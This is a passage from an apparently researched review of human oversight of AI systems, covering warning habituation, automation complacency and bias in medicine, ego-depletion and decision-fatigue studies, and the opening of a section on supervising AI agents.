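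The researchers used four warnings, two that looked like the score box and two that did not. Their published odds imply these rates of accepting the risky option:

| Warning | Looked like the score box? | After no boxes | After 14 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share your location | Very | 25% | 46% |
| Install a browser add-on | Fairly | 25% | 39% |
| Open a spreadsheet with macros | Hardly | 13% | 8% |
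| Save a program file | Hardly | 3% | 3% |

Clicking away harmless boxes nearly doubled the share of people who accepted a location request, a warning they had not yet seen in the task. The researchers call this generalization, meaning that habituation to one stimulus carries over to a similar new one. They found no carry-over to the warnings that looked different.

The researchers also checked whether people were just tired, by showing another group a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. If 14 boxes had worn people out or made them hurry through everything, their response to the duck should have changed too. This group took about 4.2 seconds to respond to the duck at the start and 4.0 seconds after the boxes, a difference that could easily be chance. For the location warning, the response time fell from 4.2 seconds to 3.1.

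The result for the location warning is fairly solid, but the rest is weaker. The add-on result passes the usual statistical threshold only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the effect can't go the other way. So few people agreed to save the program file that a large increase could have gone undetected. The warnings also differed in more than appearance. A request to save a program makes little sense to someone sorting pictures, and might have put people on guard. As Vance, Eargle and colleagues acknowledge, people may also have got faster by learning where to click. That would still be a security problem, but it would come more from practiced movement than from inattention.

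A later paper with the same title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), adds two field experiments and a brain-imaging study. It reports the same carry-over and finds that designers can reduce it by making warnings look different from notifications or by requiring a different action to dismiss them. It also argues that the process is unconscious, so it may affect even people who know which message is the warning.

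Similar warnings can also mislead people across different settings. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues describe an earlier study in which participants remembered how they had responded to one security warning and responded the same way to the next, even when the risk was greater. Some treated a warning on a bank's website as they had treated one on a library's.

### Labels on AI output

None of these researchers tested AI labels, but the formula shows why one common kind doesn't help readers decide which answers to check. A chatbot that prints "AI can make mistakes" under every answer flags 100% of wrong answers and 100% of right ones, so s and f are both 1 and the formula reduces to p. If 5% of all answers are wrong, then 5% of the answers with a disclaimer are wrong. The disclaimer may teach a new user something on the first day, but after that she loses nothing by ignoring it.

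People who have learned to ignore routine warnings may also miss an important one. Suppose a hospital's AI tool prints a standard disclaimer under every reading and, under a few, adds a note in the same gray type that the scan is unlike those its makers tested it on. A radiologist who has learned to skip the disclaimer is likely to skip the note. The security experiments suggest giving the note its own appearance and making her do something other than click "OK", perhaps mark the part of the scan she has rechecked. The note would have to stay rare, or she would get used to that as well. Permission prompts from AI agents have the same problem when the same box appears for harmless and destructive actions.

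Labels on synthetic content could also lose their effect as people see more of them. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt found that a ChatGPT label slightly lowered an article's perceived accuracy, but each participant had seen the label only once. Readers who see labels often may stop noticing them, and if platforms put the same label on trivial edits and fabrications, readers will have good reason to ignore it.

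The radiologist's habit of ignoring warnings seems unlikely to carry over from her news feed to her scans in this way, because an "AI-generated" tag on a picture of a flood looks nothing like an alert in hospital software. However, the experiments varied how alike the warnings looked, and nobody has tested whether the habit also carries over between warnings that look different but mean roughly the same thing, such as "AI made this, so be careful". Her employer is the likelier source of trouble. If the hospital buys its email assistant, meeting summaries and scan reader from one company, all three may show their warnings in the same box, and she will have dismissed that box dozens of times before she opens the first scan.

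## Why do people check less when a system is usually right?

People supervising a system that is nearly always right have too few reasons to check it, whereas alert fatigue comes from too many false alarms. If a radiologist's AI tool misreads one head scan in 200, she could easily check a hundred readings in a row without finding an error, and each check that finds nothing makes the next one feel less necessary.

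Researchers distinguish automation complacency from automation bias. Complacency means monitoring a usually reliable system less closely than its errors warrant. Automation bias means following a machine's advice, or taking its lack of a warning as reassurance, despite evidence to the contrary. A radiologist who barely glances at a scan because the tool has marked it clean is complacent. If she notices a faint bright patch but dismisses it because the tool found nothing, she is showing automation bias.

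### The work that is left over

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the underlying problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who has to watch for failures and take over when one happens. Automation leaves the operator poorly prepared for both jobs. Operators who no longer run the plant by hand lose manual skill and forget knowledge they rarely use. Yet they have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual. They also lack a feel for what the plant is doing at that moment, whereas operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get one.

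Bainbridge cited Mackworth's experiments and thought that watching for failures was close to impossible. She added that an operator will not monitor a system effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making him write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The operator also has to judge the decisions of a computer that the company installed because it makes better decisions than he does. He can't repeat its calculations in real time, so he can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

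Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, which later operators would lack. Radiologists who learned to read scans before AI tools arrived are in a similar position to those earlier operators.

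Her paper is mainly an argument. The word "impossible" was too strong, since the accuracy of Mackworth's participants fell only modestly. His experiments also did not show what happens when a person supervises a machine that does most of the detecting.

### One task among three

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this with 40 people and a flight simulation on a personal computer. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had already described the main experiment, in which 24 adults did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the center of a window, switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at the right level, and watched four gauges for faults. A computer did most of the gauge monitoring. When it detected a fault, it showed a red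 light and fixed the problem within four seconds. When it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to press a key.

Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. The computer caught 14 of them in every block for some participants and nine in every block for an equal number of others. For the remaining participants, it alternated between 14 and nine from one block to the next. Everyone completed 12 blocks over four sessions.

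The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. In every block after that, people with an uneven computer caught significantly more of the faults it missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with a steady computer stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off without warning. People used to a steady computer improved but did not catch up.

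People neglected the gauges when the computer performed consistently, whether it caught 14 of every 16 faults or only nine. The difference between the two groups was not significant, though with so few participants a real one could have gone unnoticed. The result still suggests that "usually right" doesn't quite describe what makes people stop looking. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that people would form a fixed view of a device early on and keep it if the device kept behaving the same way.

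Inattention can cancel much of the advantage of a better machine. The computer with varying reliability caught about 72% of faults on average, so a person who catches 80% of the faults it misses brings the total to about 94%. If a computer steadily catches 87.5% and its supervisor catches none of the rest, the total stays at 87.5%.

In the other experiment, people who had only the gauges to watch caught what the computer missed very efficiently, regardless of how reliable it was. People became complacent only when other tasks competed for their attention, which is the most important result for the worry about ambient content.

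### From the joystick to the inbox

This is the best experimental link between load from outside a monitoring task and weaker monitoring, but the other tasks went on at the same time as the monitoring, and the joystick needed almost constant attention. Junk that the radiologist read at breakfast does not demand her attention in this way in the afternoon. The experiment did not test whether a load that has ended still affects monitoring.

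Messages that arrive while she is reading scans are a closer match, but an email can wait until she has finished, whereas the target on the screen drifted away if nobody steered it. The researchers had also told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, though they still had to supervise the computer. A hospital does much the same when it makes checking an AI tool a side duty for someone who already has a full workload. That seems a more direct parallel than a feed full of fake pictures.

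The results also do not show that removing distractions would keep her alert all day. Sessions lasted 30 minutes, the gauges needed attention at least twice every ten minutes, and Mackworth's participants performed worse after half an hour even though they had nothing else to do.

### Where attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argue that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of how people allocate attention. When several tasks compete, people shift attention away from the one a machine seems to be handling. With automation bias, a person may have contrary evidence on the screen but give it too little attention to act on it. This can lead to omission errors, where the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, or commission errors, where the person follows wrong advice.

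According to Parasuraman and Manzey, experts are susceptible to both complacency and automation bias. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training, instructions and teamwork do not prevent automation bias. The attentional account helps explain this. A radiologist who knows how to recognize a bleed can still miss one if she doesn't look at that part of the scan. If she is told to "check carefully", she still doesn't know which scan needs the care, and she has just as much other work to do. Her experience may even lead her to look less if she has often seen the tool get things right.

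### How much checking is enough?

Checking a reliable system less can also be the right decision under the break-even rule, so a missed error does not by itself prove that anyone was complacent. To show complacency, researchers first need to work out how often the person should have checked.

In the flight simulation, suppose a fault stays visible for ten seconds and one glance covers all four gauges. Someone who glances every T seconds, with T at least 10, catches 10/T of the faults that the computer misses. If the computer misses two faults in ten minutes, glancing every ten seconds takes 60 glances and catches both, or 30 glances per fault. Glancing every 30 seconds takes 20 glances and catches two thirds of a fault on average, which is also 30 glances per fault.

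The best strategy is to look every ten seconds if a caught fault is worth more than 30 glances, and not to look at all if it is worth less. With a worse computer that misses seven faults, the threshold falls to about nine glances. Someone who values a caught fault at 100 glances should look every ten seconds with either computer, so a more reliable computer doesn't always justify looking less.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* develops a fuller model of a flight simulation like this one and also finds that the best strategy does not depend on the computer's reliability. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with steady, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than others did, but became more efficient over time. The paper describes this improvement as inconsistent with complacency. If people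 were growing complacent, their monitoring should have got worse as their trust grew.

This is a fair objection to inferring a state of mind from a low detection rate. But a missed bleed harms the patient whatever the reason the radiologist missed it. The optimal amount of checking also depends on how much harm the researchers assume a missed fault does. And in the 1992 report, people whose computer was unevenly reliable caught far more faults without doing significantly worse at the joystick or fuel task, which suggests the others had attention to spare.

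Checking only as often as the error rate justifies also makes it harder to notice when that rate changes, because people learn the error rate by checking. Suppose a software update raises the scan tool's error rate from 0.5% to 5%. A radiologist who carefully checks every reading will find an error after 20 readings on average. If she checks one reading in 20, it will take her an average of 400 readings, and by then the tool will have made about 20 errors, nearly all of them unnoticed.

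*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so it was hard for them to notice how often the model was wrong overall.

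### Radiologists and wrong advice

In an experiment on automation bias that Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to use a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

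| Radiologists | Correct ratings with correct advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped considerably, more than the attentional account might lead us to expect, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong. Because the table compares wrong advice with correct advice rather than no advice, each drop combines the harm from bad suggestions with the loss of good ones. No patient's care depended on the answers, and the advice was wrong in 30% of the later cases, far more often than with tools in clinical use. Readers using a real tool would see fewer wrong suggestions but would have better reasons to believe them.

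A smaller study tested a situation closer to that of the radiologist whose tool marks a head scan as clean. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eyes. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers had the same images both times, so the missing prompt seems to have led them to overlook or dismiss cancers they could otherwise find.

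AI-assisted screening can still find more cancers overall. As a rough calculation, suppose that readers working alone find 71% of all cancers, and that with the AI they find every cancer it flags and 39% of the rest. They then find more with the AI as long as it flags more than about 52% of cancers. In a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women that Sánchez describes, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening by two readers, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common. Readers may well have become worse at catching the AI's misses, but if so, the additional cancers it helped them find more than made up for it.

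### When the advice comes from a language model

A radiologist can inspect a flagged patch of a scan in seconds, but checking a chatbot's written diagnosis is harder because it takes much the same reasoning as making one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred to AI more as its output became harder to verify.

A 2025 trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training protects doctors from automation bias. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Half got its normal suggestions, while the others got suggestions that contained deliberate, serious errors for three of the six cases.

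Physicians who got normal suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who got flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). Because the suggestions contained errors in only half of the second group's cases, the drop on those cases was probably around twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT. The trial shows that trained physicians can still be misled, but it had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training reduced the harm.

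A doctor who agrees with an AI system's wrong suggestion may have made the same mistake independently, rather than because of automation bias. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some.

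When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. About two thirds of the agreement might have happened without the assistant, and the remaining 17 points could be chance, since the difference was not statistically significant. Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which doctors listed the correct diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%. The research team included someone from the company that makes the assistant, and the doctors without it weren't allowed to look anything up.

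Doctors can also make mistakes by ignoring good advice. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why the physicians gained so little, but they may have dismissed correct suggestions. Telling doctors to distrust AI could lead them to dismiss more. Doctors can also defer too much to other people. Sánchez mentions an experiment in which the same wrong advice did similar damage whether physicians thought it came from AI or from a human expert.

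Cues about particular cases look more promising than general warnings. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT, which contained serious errors in three of the cases. Some physicians also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green accuracy rating based on the judgments of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the suggestions. This fits the attentional account, since a red rating shows a doctor which suggestions to check more carefully. But the physicians got both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. Warnings are also easier to take seriously when half the cases contain errors, as they did here, than when one in a hundred does.

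### Colonoscopy without the AI

Relying on AI could also make people perform worse when they work without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can highlight possible ones on the screen. In one randomized trial that Sánchez cites, such software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

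Budzyń's team looked only at procedures done without the software, comparing the three months before four centers introduced it with the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors who did the procedures found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the second group. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

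Sánchez treats this as an early signal and gives several reasons for caution. The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or something else may have changed at the centers. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline lasts, and all four centers were in one country.

Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. It seems unlikely that experienced specialists forgot within three months what an adenoma looks like. They may have got used to waiting for the software to highlight something and searched less thoroughly when it was off. If so, their detection rate might recover after a short time working without it, whereas lost skill would take practice to rebuild. The study can't distinguish these explanations. Bainbridge's concern about later operators is even harder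 to test, because it applies to doctors who have never worked without AI.

### Which habits carry over?

If inattention explains the Polish result, that result is the closest thing here to direct evidence for the habit route, because the doctors carried a way of working they learned in one situation into another. But they were doing the same procedure in both situations, and the radiologist's inbox has much less in common with her scans.

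Her experience with junk also differs from what makes people complacent. She relaxes about the scan tool because it keeps being right, whereas she skims AI-written email because little depends on it, and she may well find mistakes when she looks closely. If she drew a lesson from this about AI in general, it might be to check her scans more carefully, as people did when their flight computer's reliability varied. A habit of checking scans too lightly is more likely to come from the scan tool itself. After several thousand correct readings, she might check it less even if she had never seen any slop.

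The habit might carry over more easily to important documents that look like ordinary office text, such as hospital discharge summaries. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* describes a pilot of 100 admissions in which junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones. Senior doctors found more errors in the AI-written summaries. The junior doctors may have made fewer edits partly because the AI's prose needed less polishing, and nobody measured what else they had read that day. Still, a doctor who has skimmed AI-written minutes all morning could easily skim a discharge summary too, since both call for the same kind of reading, unlike checking a scan for a bleed.

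## Does effort spent on small checks weaken later, important ones?

Small checks can weaken later ones through fatigue only if effort on one task makes a person worse at a different task afterward. For example, a radiologist tired from judging emails and pictures would have to read head scans less well that afternoon, even though the two kinds of judgment have little in common. Psychologists have been testing the general claim since the 1990s and still disagree sharply about the results.

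### Radishes, chocolates and 23 laboratories

In the standard experiment, researchers randomly assign people to a demanding or an easy first task, then give everyone the same second task, which differs from the first. If the people who had the demanding task do worse on the second one, their earlier effort is probably the reason.

In *Ego depletion* (1998), Roy Baumeister and his colleagues made some participants eat radishes while leaving chocolates alone. Everyone then tried unsolvable puzzles. According to lecture slides by Baumeister, the radish group gave up after about 8 minutes, compared with 19 for the chocolate group and 21 for people who got no food. Baumeister's team proposed that self-control, choice and other acts of will all draw on one limited resource, and called its temporary exhaustion ego depletion. If they were right, small judgments could leave an overseer with less of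 that resource for important ones.

Hundreds of experiments seemed to show that exerting self-control on one task worsens performance on the next. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, recall that their pooled analysis of published studies found an effect of d = 0.62. Another team then corrected for bias among small studies, which are more likely to be published if they find an effect, and got an estimate close to zero.

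This d is Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. It differs from the d′ of signal detection theory.

Groups of laboratories tried to settle the matter by agreeing on a procedure in advance and pooling their results. In the first such project, in 2016, people in the demanding condition had to press a key for words containing an "e" with no other vowel next to it. Discover Magazine reports that two of the 23 laboratories found a significant depletion effect and one found a significant opposite effect. The combined effect was 0.04, which could easily be chance.

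For *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues asked specialists to suggest better tasks. Some laboratories had people cross out letters under a difficult rule and then try unsolvable puzzles. The rest had people write a story without using certain letters and then answer questions that called for careful estimates. The effect size was 0.06 and not statistically significant. The planned analysis excluded 30% of participants, mostly for making too many errors, not being native speakers or using their phones. With everyone included, the effect was significant but still only 0.08.

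*A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect*, by Dang, Barker and colleagues, found that people did slightly worse on a second task when the first had been demanding rather than easy. The effect size was 0.10, which was small but statistically significant. The researchers chose tasks that had produced a sizable effect in an earlier experiment. In the demanding first task, people named the ink color of words that usually spelled a different color. In the second task, a sign flashed on one side of the screen and people identified a letter that appeared briefly on the other. Averaged across the 12 laboratories, people misidentified 40% of the letters after the demanding task and 38% after the easy one.

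In *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) then made the first task much longer. People did a demanding version of the flashing-sign task for 30 to 40 minutes, then took a test of whether they could hold back a response. This time the effect was 0.31 to 0.35, with almost no variation among the 14 samples.

The table's last column gives each effect as the chance that a randomly chosen person from the easy condition outperforms a randomly chosen person from the demanding one, assuming scores follow a bell curve. With no effect, the chance would be 50%.

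| Evidence | People | d | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled published studies, uncorrected | Many small studies | 0.62 | 67% |
| 23 laboratories, 2016 | 2,141 | 0.04 | 51% |
| Vohs and colleagues, 36 laboratories | 3,531 | 0.06 | 52% |
| Dang and colleagues, 12 laboratories | 1,775 | 0.10 | 53% |
| Dang and colleagues, 2025, 14 samples | 2,078 | 0.31–0.35 | 59–60% |

An effect of 0.3 is modest for any one person but could matter to a hospital. Suppose rested radiologists catch an average of 84% of an AI tool's errors, with a standard deviation of eight percentage points between radiologists. An effect of 0.3 would lower the average to about 82%, so they would miss roughly one more of every 50 errors the tool makes.

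### Is it just fatigue?

Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who took part in the 2021 project, thinks the long experiment demonstrated ordinary fatigue. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, he calls the new result convincing but says it does not validate the older studies, whose first tasks typically lasted a few minutes. Each of their claims about impulse buying, prejudice and so on would need a new test with a longer task. He also points out that, in the original theory, depletion was distinct from fatigue and could result from brief acts of self-control.

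In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister regards the same result as a vindication of the theory. He argues that most failed replications never depleted their participants, so they did not test the theory. He also thinks chance cannot explain hundreds of positive findings, because it would have produced just as many in the opposite direction.

That last argument works only if researchers publish both kinds of result equally often. In the 2016 project, which reported every laboratory's result, significant findings did go both ways. The complaint about weak first tasks is more reasonable. In *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, Englert and Bertrams (2021) point out that participants in 2016 had no habit of pressing a key for every "e", so the harder rule did not require them to override one. They also suspect that 15 minutes of crossing out letters bored the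 comparison group in the 2021 project, and that coping with boredom takes self-control too.

Vohs and colleagues did find a larger effect among participants who reported more fatigue, which seems to support Baumeister. But participants reported their fatigue after the second task, so some may have reported more because they had just struggled with that task.

How long the effort lasts matters more to an overseer than what the effect is called. Baumeister and Inzlicht both accept that longer effort has larger effects, and the big studies with short first tasks found effects of 0.10 or less. Even a long task may not impair every later task that matters. Both tasks in the 2025 experiment required people to suppress an automatic response, so they were more alike than reading email and reading scans.

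In one experiment, the second task was to watch for rare signals. Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022), in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, report that Satterfield's team first gave people a task that tired their self-control. These people performed no differently over the watch from people who had not done the tiring task. If the first task was short, as most were, the large replications would lead us to expect this result. The experiment is still a closer match to oversight than those that used puzzles or radishes.

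### Running out of effort, or spending it elsewhere

Tired people might do worse because they have used up something they need, or because they could still do the work but no longer find it worth the effort. Robert Kurzban and his colleagues developed the second idea into the opportunity-cost model. On their account, the mind can do only so much at once, so concentrating on one task means giving up others, including daydreaming, which is always available and immediately pleasant. *Feeling the force* explains that if the reward for a task is fixed, continuing seems less and less worthwhile. The person feels this as fatigue and puts in less effort.

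Baumeister has also revised his theory. He reports that depleted people performed well again when his team offered them a good incentive, but were even more depleted afterward. He concluded that people start conserving energy before it runs out, as tired athletes do.

| | Resource is used up | Resource is conserved | Opportunity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pay or stakes | Little recovery | Recovery now | Recovery now |
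| After an extra burst of effort | Still depleted | Worse than before | No extra decline expected |
| Rest | Necessary | Necessary eventually | Helpful, but a more rewarding task should help too |

Evidence that motivation matters counts against the simplest version, in which the resource is used up. Motivated people decline less in long attention tasks, which Lupiáñez and colleagues take as evidence against lost capacity. But the smaller decline also fits the conservation theory, since neither of the two studies they summarize shows what happened to those people afterward.

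High stakes do not completely prevent lapses in attention. Baumeister notes that navy sonar operators could not keep their attention on the screen indefinitely, even though missing a submarine might kill them. Urging did not help Mackworth's participants either, so telling people that a task is important may do less than giving them a real reward.

The opportunity-cost model fits with the break-even rule for checking. If fatigue triples the perceived cost of a check, c, from $10 to $30, the break-even loss rises from $250 to $750, given the same error and detection rates. A tired radiologist would stop checking some minor documents but would still check one in which an error could cost $100,000. The checks skipped because of fatigue would mostly be ones that were barely worth making.

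This is reassuring only if she notices what is at stake. If the tool misreads one scan in 200, the break-even loss for a tired reader rises to $7,500, still far below the cost of a missed bleed. But she feels the effort of every check and almost never sees the harm it might prevent.

### The judges and their lunch

The most famous evidence from real decisions comes from Israeli parole hearings. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges over 50 days. The judges took two food breaks a day. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favor fell from about 65% to nearly zero over each session, then returned to about 65% after a break.

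Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges default to leaving the prisoner's situation as it is. For someone checking AI outputs, the default is usually to approve, so a checker who reacted to fatigue as the judges seemed to would let more errors through.

Critics have offered other explanations for the pattern. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard argued that prisoners were more likely to have a lawyer if they appeared soon after a break. Glöckner argued that judges may try to keep sessions to a certain length. Favorable rulings took longer, 7.4 minutes on average compared with 5.2, so a judge who avoided starting a long case just before lunch would tend to end the session with refusals. But the judge would have to guess which cases would be long, and Danziger and colleagues say the judges did not know the details of upcoming cases.

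Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, collected new data on 804 rulings from the same setting. The share of prisoners who got parole fell from about 60% to about 30% over a session. The decline remained after accounting for lawyers, and the researchers found little sign that judges were aiming for a particular session length. These results make the original finding harder to dismiss entirely, but also suggest that the original decline was exaggerated.

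The 2025 paper is not an independent confirmation, since two of its four authors also worked on the 2011 study. The two papers also give different accounts of how the order of cases was determined. The 2011 paper says the order nearly always depended on when the prisoner's lawyer arrived. The 2025 paper cites officials who said the prison service set the order at random, although late vans and lawyers sometimes changed it. If the order was not quite random, the later prisoners may have differed in some way that neither team measured.

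Even if the decline in the parole approval rate is real, hunger or bad mood could have caused it. The decline also doesn't show that judges became worse at telling good candidates for parole from bad ones. In signal detection terms, their criterion may have changed without any change in their sensitivity.

### Tired nurses and fresh nurses

Medical researchers have found similar patterns over a working day. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) summarize studies in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics and opioids later in the day. At one orthopedic clinic, surgeons scheduled operations for about 40% of the patients they saw first in a half-day shift and 20% of those they saw last. Researchers often call this decision fatigue, meaning that making many decisions worsens later ones.

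In such studies, patients who come late may differ from those who come early. A clinic may schedule its simplest cases last, or people may put off a visit until the pain gets worse. Andersson's team, which included the lead researcher of the orthopedic study, looked for a setting without this problem.

They found one at Sweden's national medical helpline, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care. Calls go to whichever nurse is available, in an essentially random order, and shifts overlap in the afternoon. Nurses finishing a morning shift therefore take the same kinds of calls at the same time as nurses who have just arrived. In the sample, the morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and handled about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for about half an hour and handled four.

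The researchers fixed their predictions and analysis before they had access to the data. They expected tired nurses to choose their own most common rating more often and to rate calls as more urgent, since that is safer when a nurse hasn't asked enough questions to rule out something serious. Neither happened to any important degree. Tired nurses rated calls 0.07 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4, and the small increase in their use of their usual rating could easily be due to chance. Calls just before and just after a break also differed slightly, but in the opposite direction to the predictions. In all four main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

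A researcher could easily have drawn the opposite conclusion from the helpline records. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 15% of callers at around eight in the morning and 21% at midnight. Callers at midnight probably have more urgent problems, partly because ordinary clinics are closed, but the increase looks like decision fatigue.

This is the strongest field evidence here against the fatigue route. The data set covers 231,076 calls and 174 nurses, but the main tests used at most 9,648 calls. The researchers did not measure how tired the nurses felt, and software guided the nurses through each call. Most importantly, nobody checked whether the ratings were correct. A tired nurse who rated some calls too high and others too low could leave the average unchanged. The study is good evidence that fatigue did not shift the nurses' criterion much, but weaker evidence that it did not lower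 their sensitivity.

That may help explain why more than six hours of real work seemed to have less effect than 40 minutes in a laboratory. The experiment measured mistakes, while the helpline study measured a tendency toward certain choices. The work also differed. Each nurse was talking to a new person who might be seriously ill, which gave her a reason to keep trying, and she had a few minutes between calls, partly for paperwork.

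### Glances, workslop and forced effort

People put much less effort into ambient content than into the tasks in these experiments. If the radiologist spends ten seconds wondering about each of 60 doubtful pictures and messages, that adds up to ten minutes over a day. She can stop whenever she likes, and most of the time she doesn't try to reach a verdict. Participants in the 2025 experiment had to concentrate for three or four times as long, at a pace they didn't choose, and went straight on to the second task, whereas the radiologist has meetings, lunch and other work in between. On this evidence, tiredness from ambient content is unlikely to be a major cause of missed errors on her scans.

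People report that checking AI output is tiring. In *Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts* (2026), 310 participants described mental strain from handling AI responses and repeatedly verifying them. They were using AI for academic work, which takes far more effort than glancing at a feed. The study did not measure whether they made more mistakes afterward.

Workslop is a more plausible source of fatigue than the news feed. BetterUp's respondents said each piece took them nearly two hours to deal with, much longer than the first task in any of the large experiments. A radiologist who spent the early afternoon sorting out a colleague's AI-written report might well read her next scans less carefully. But at the reported average of 3.4 hours a month, this would happen only about twice a month. Fatigue is a more serious concern for people whose jobs consist of checking, such as the curl maintainers.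 They may face an important report after a day of reading others, but their fatigue would come from the oversight work itself.

Later checks will probably also weaken less when the task is important. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their interest in the task. One said they would not use the AI's output directly for high-priority work. Another became "mindless" once the system seemed to be doing a good job, which suggests that confidence in the AI can make people check less carefully even when the stakes are high. Participants were describing their own behavior, and they may check important work less carefully than they think.

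No published study appears to have exposed people to AI-generated content and then tested them on a separate, high-stakes oversight task. Loth and colleagues measured a decline within a single task, so their experiment cannot show whether fatigue carries over to another. The case against fatigue carrying over therefore relies on research about other kinds of effort, and a direct test could still overturn it.

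Researchers could test this by randomly assigning reviewers to spend 40 minutes on an ordinary feed full of AI-made material, on a feed of human-made material, or resting. Everyone would then review the same set of AI readings with known errors, and some would earn a bonus for each error they caught. Another group could be required to judge every item in the feed, to separate the effect of forced effort from that of exposure alone. The researchers would need to count false alarms as well as hits, because a feed full of obvious fakes might make people more suspicious instead of more tired.

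The main difficulty in testing this is finding enough people. Inzlicht estimates that it takes about 320 participants to reliably detect an effect as large as the one in the 2025 experiment. Smaller effects require more people, in inverse proportion to the square of the effect size, so comparing just two groups would take about 3,100 people if the true effect size were 0.1. Few hospitals could provide that many radiologists. Testing the same reviewers on several days, with different material before each test, would considerably reduce the number needed.

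## How well do people oversee AI agents that produce many outputs?

An AI agent works toward a goal by taking a series of actions, such as searching websites, editing files or running commands, without waiting for a person to request each one. A person supervising it may have to judge dozens of actions in a session, nearly all of them harmless. Much of the evidence on how well people do this comes from programming, where researchers can plant an error and see who catches it.

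### What the supervisor sees

A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug can step in at three points. Before starting, the agent may present a plan for approval. While it works, it may show permission prompts, which let the programmer allow or refuse an action. Afterward, the programmer can review the finished code, usually with a log of what the agent did. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners may set limits in advance, follow the agent as it works or review the result.

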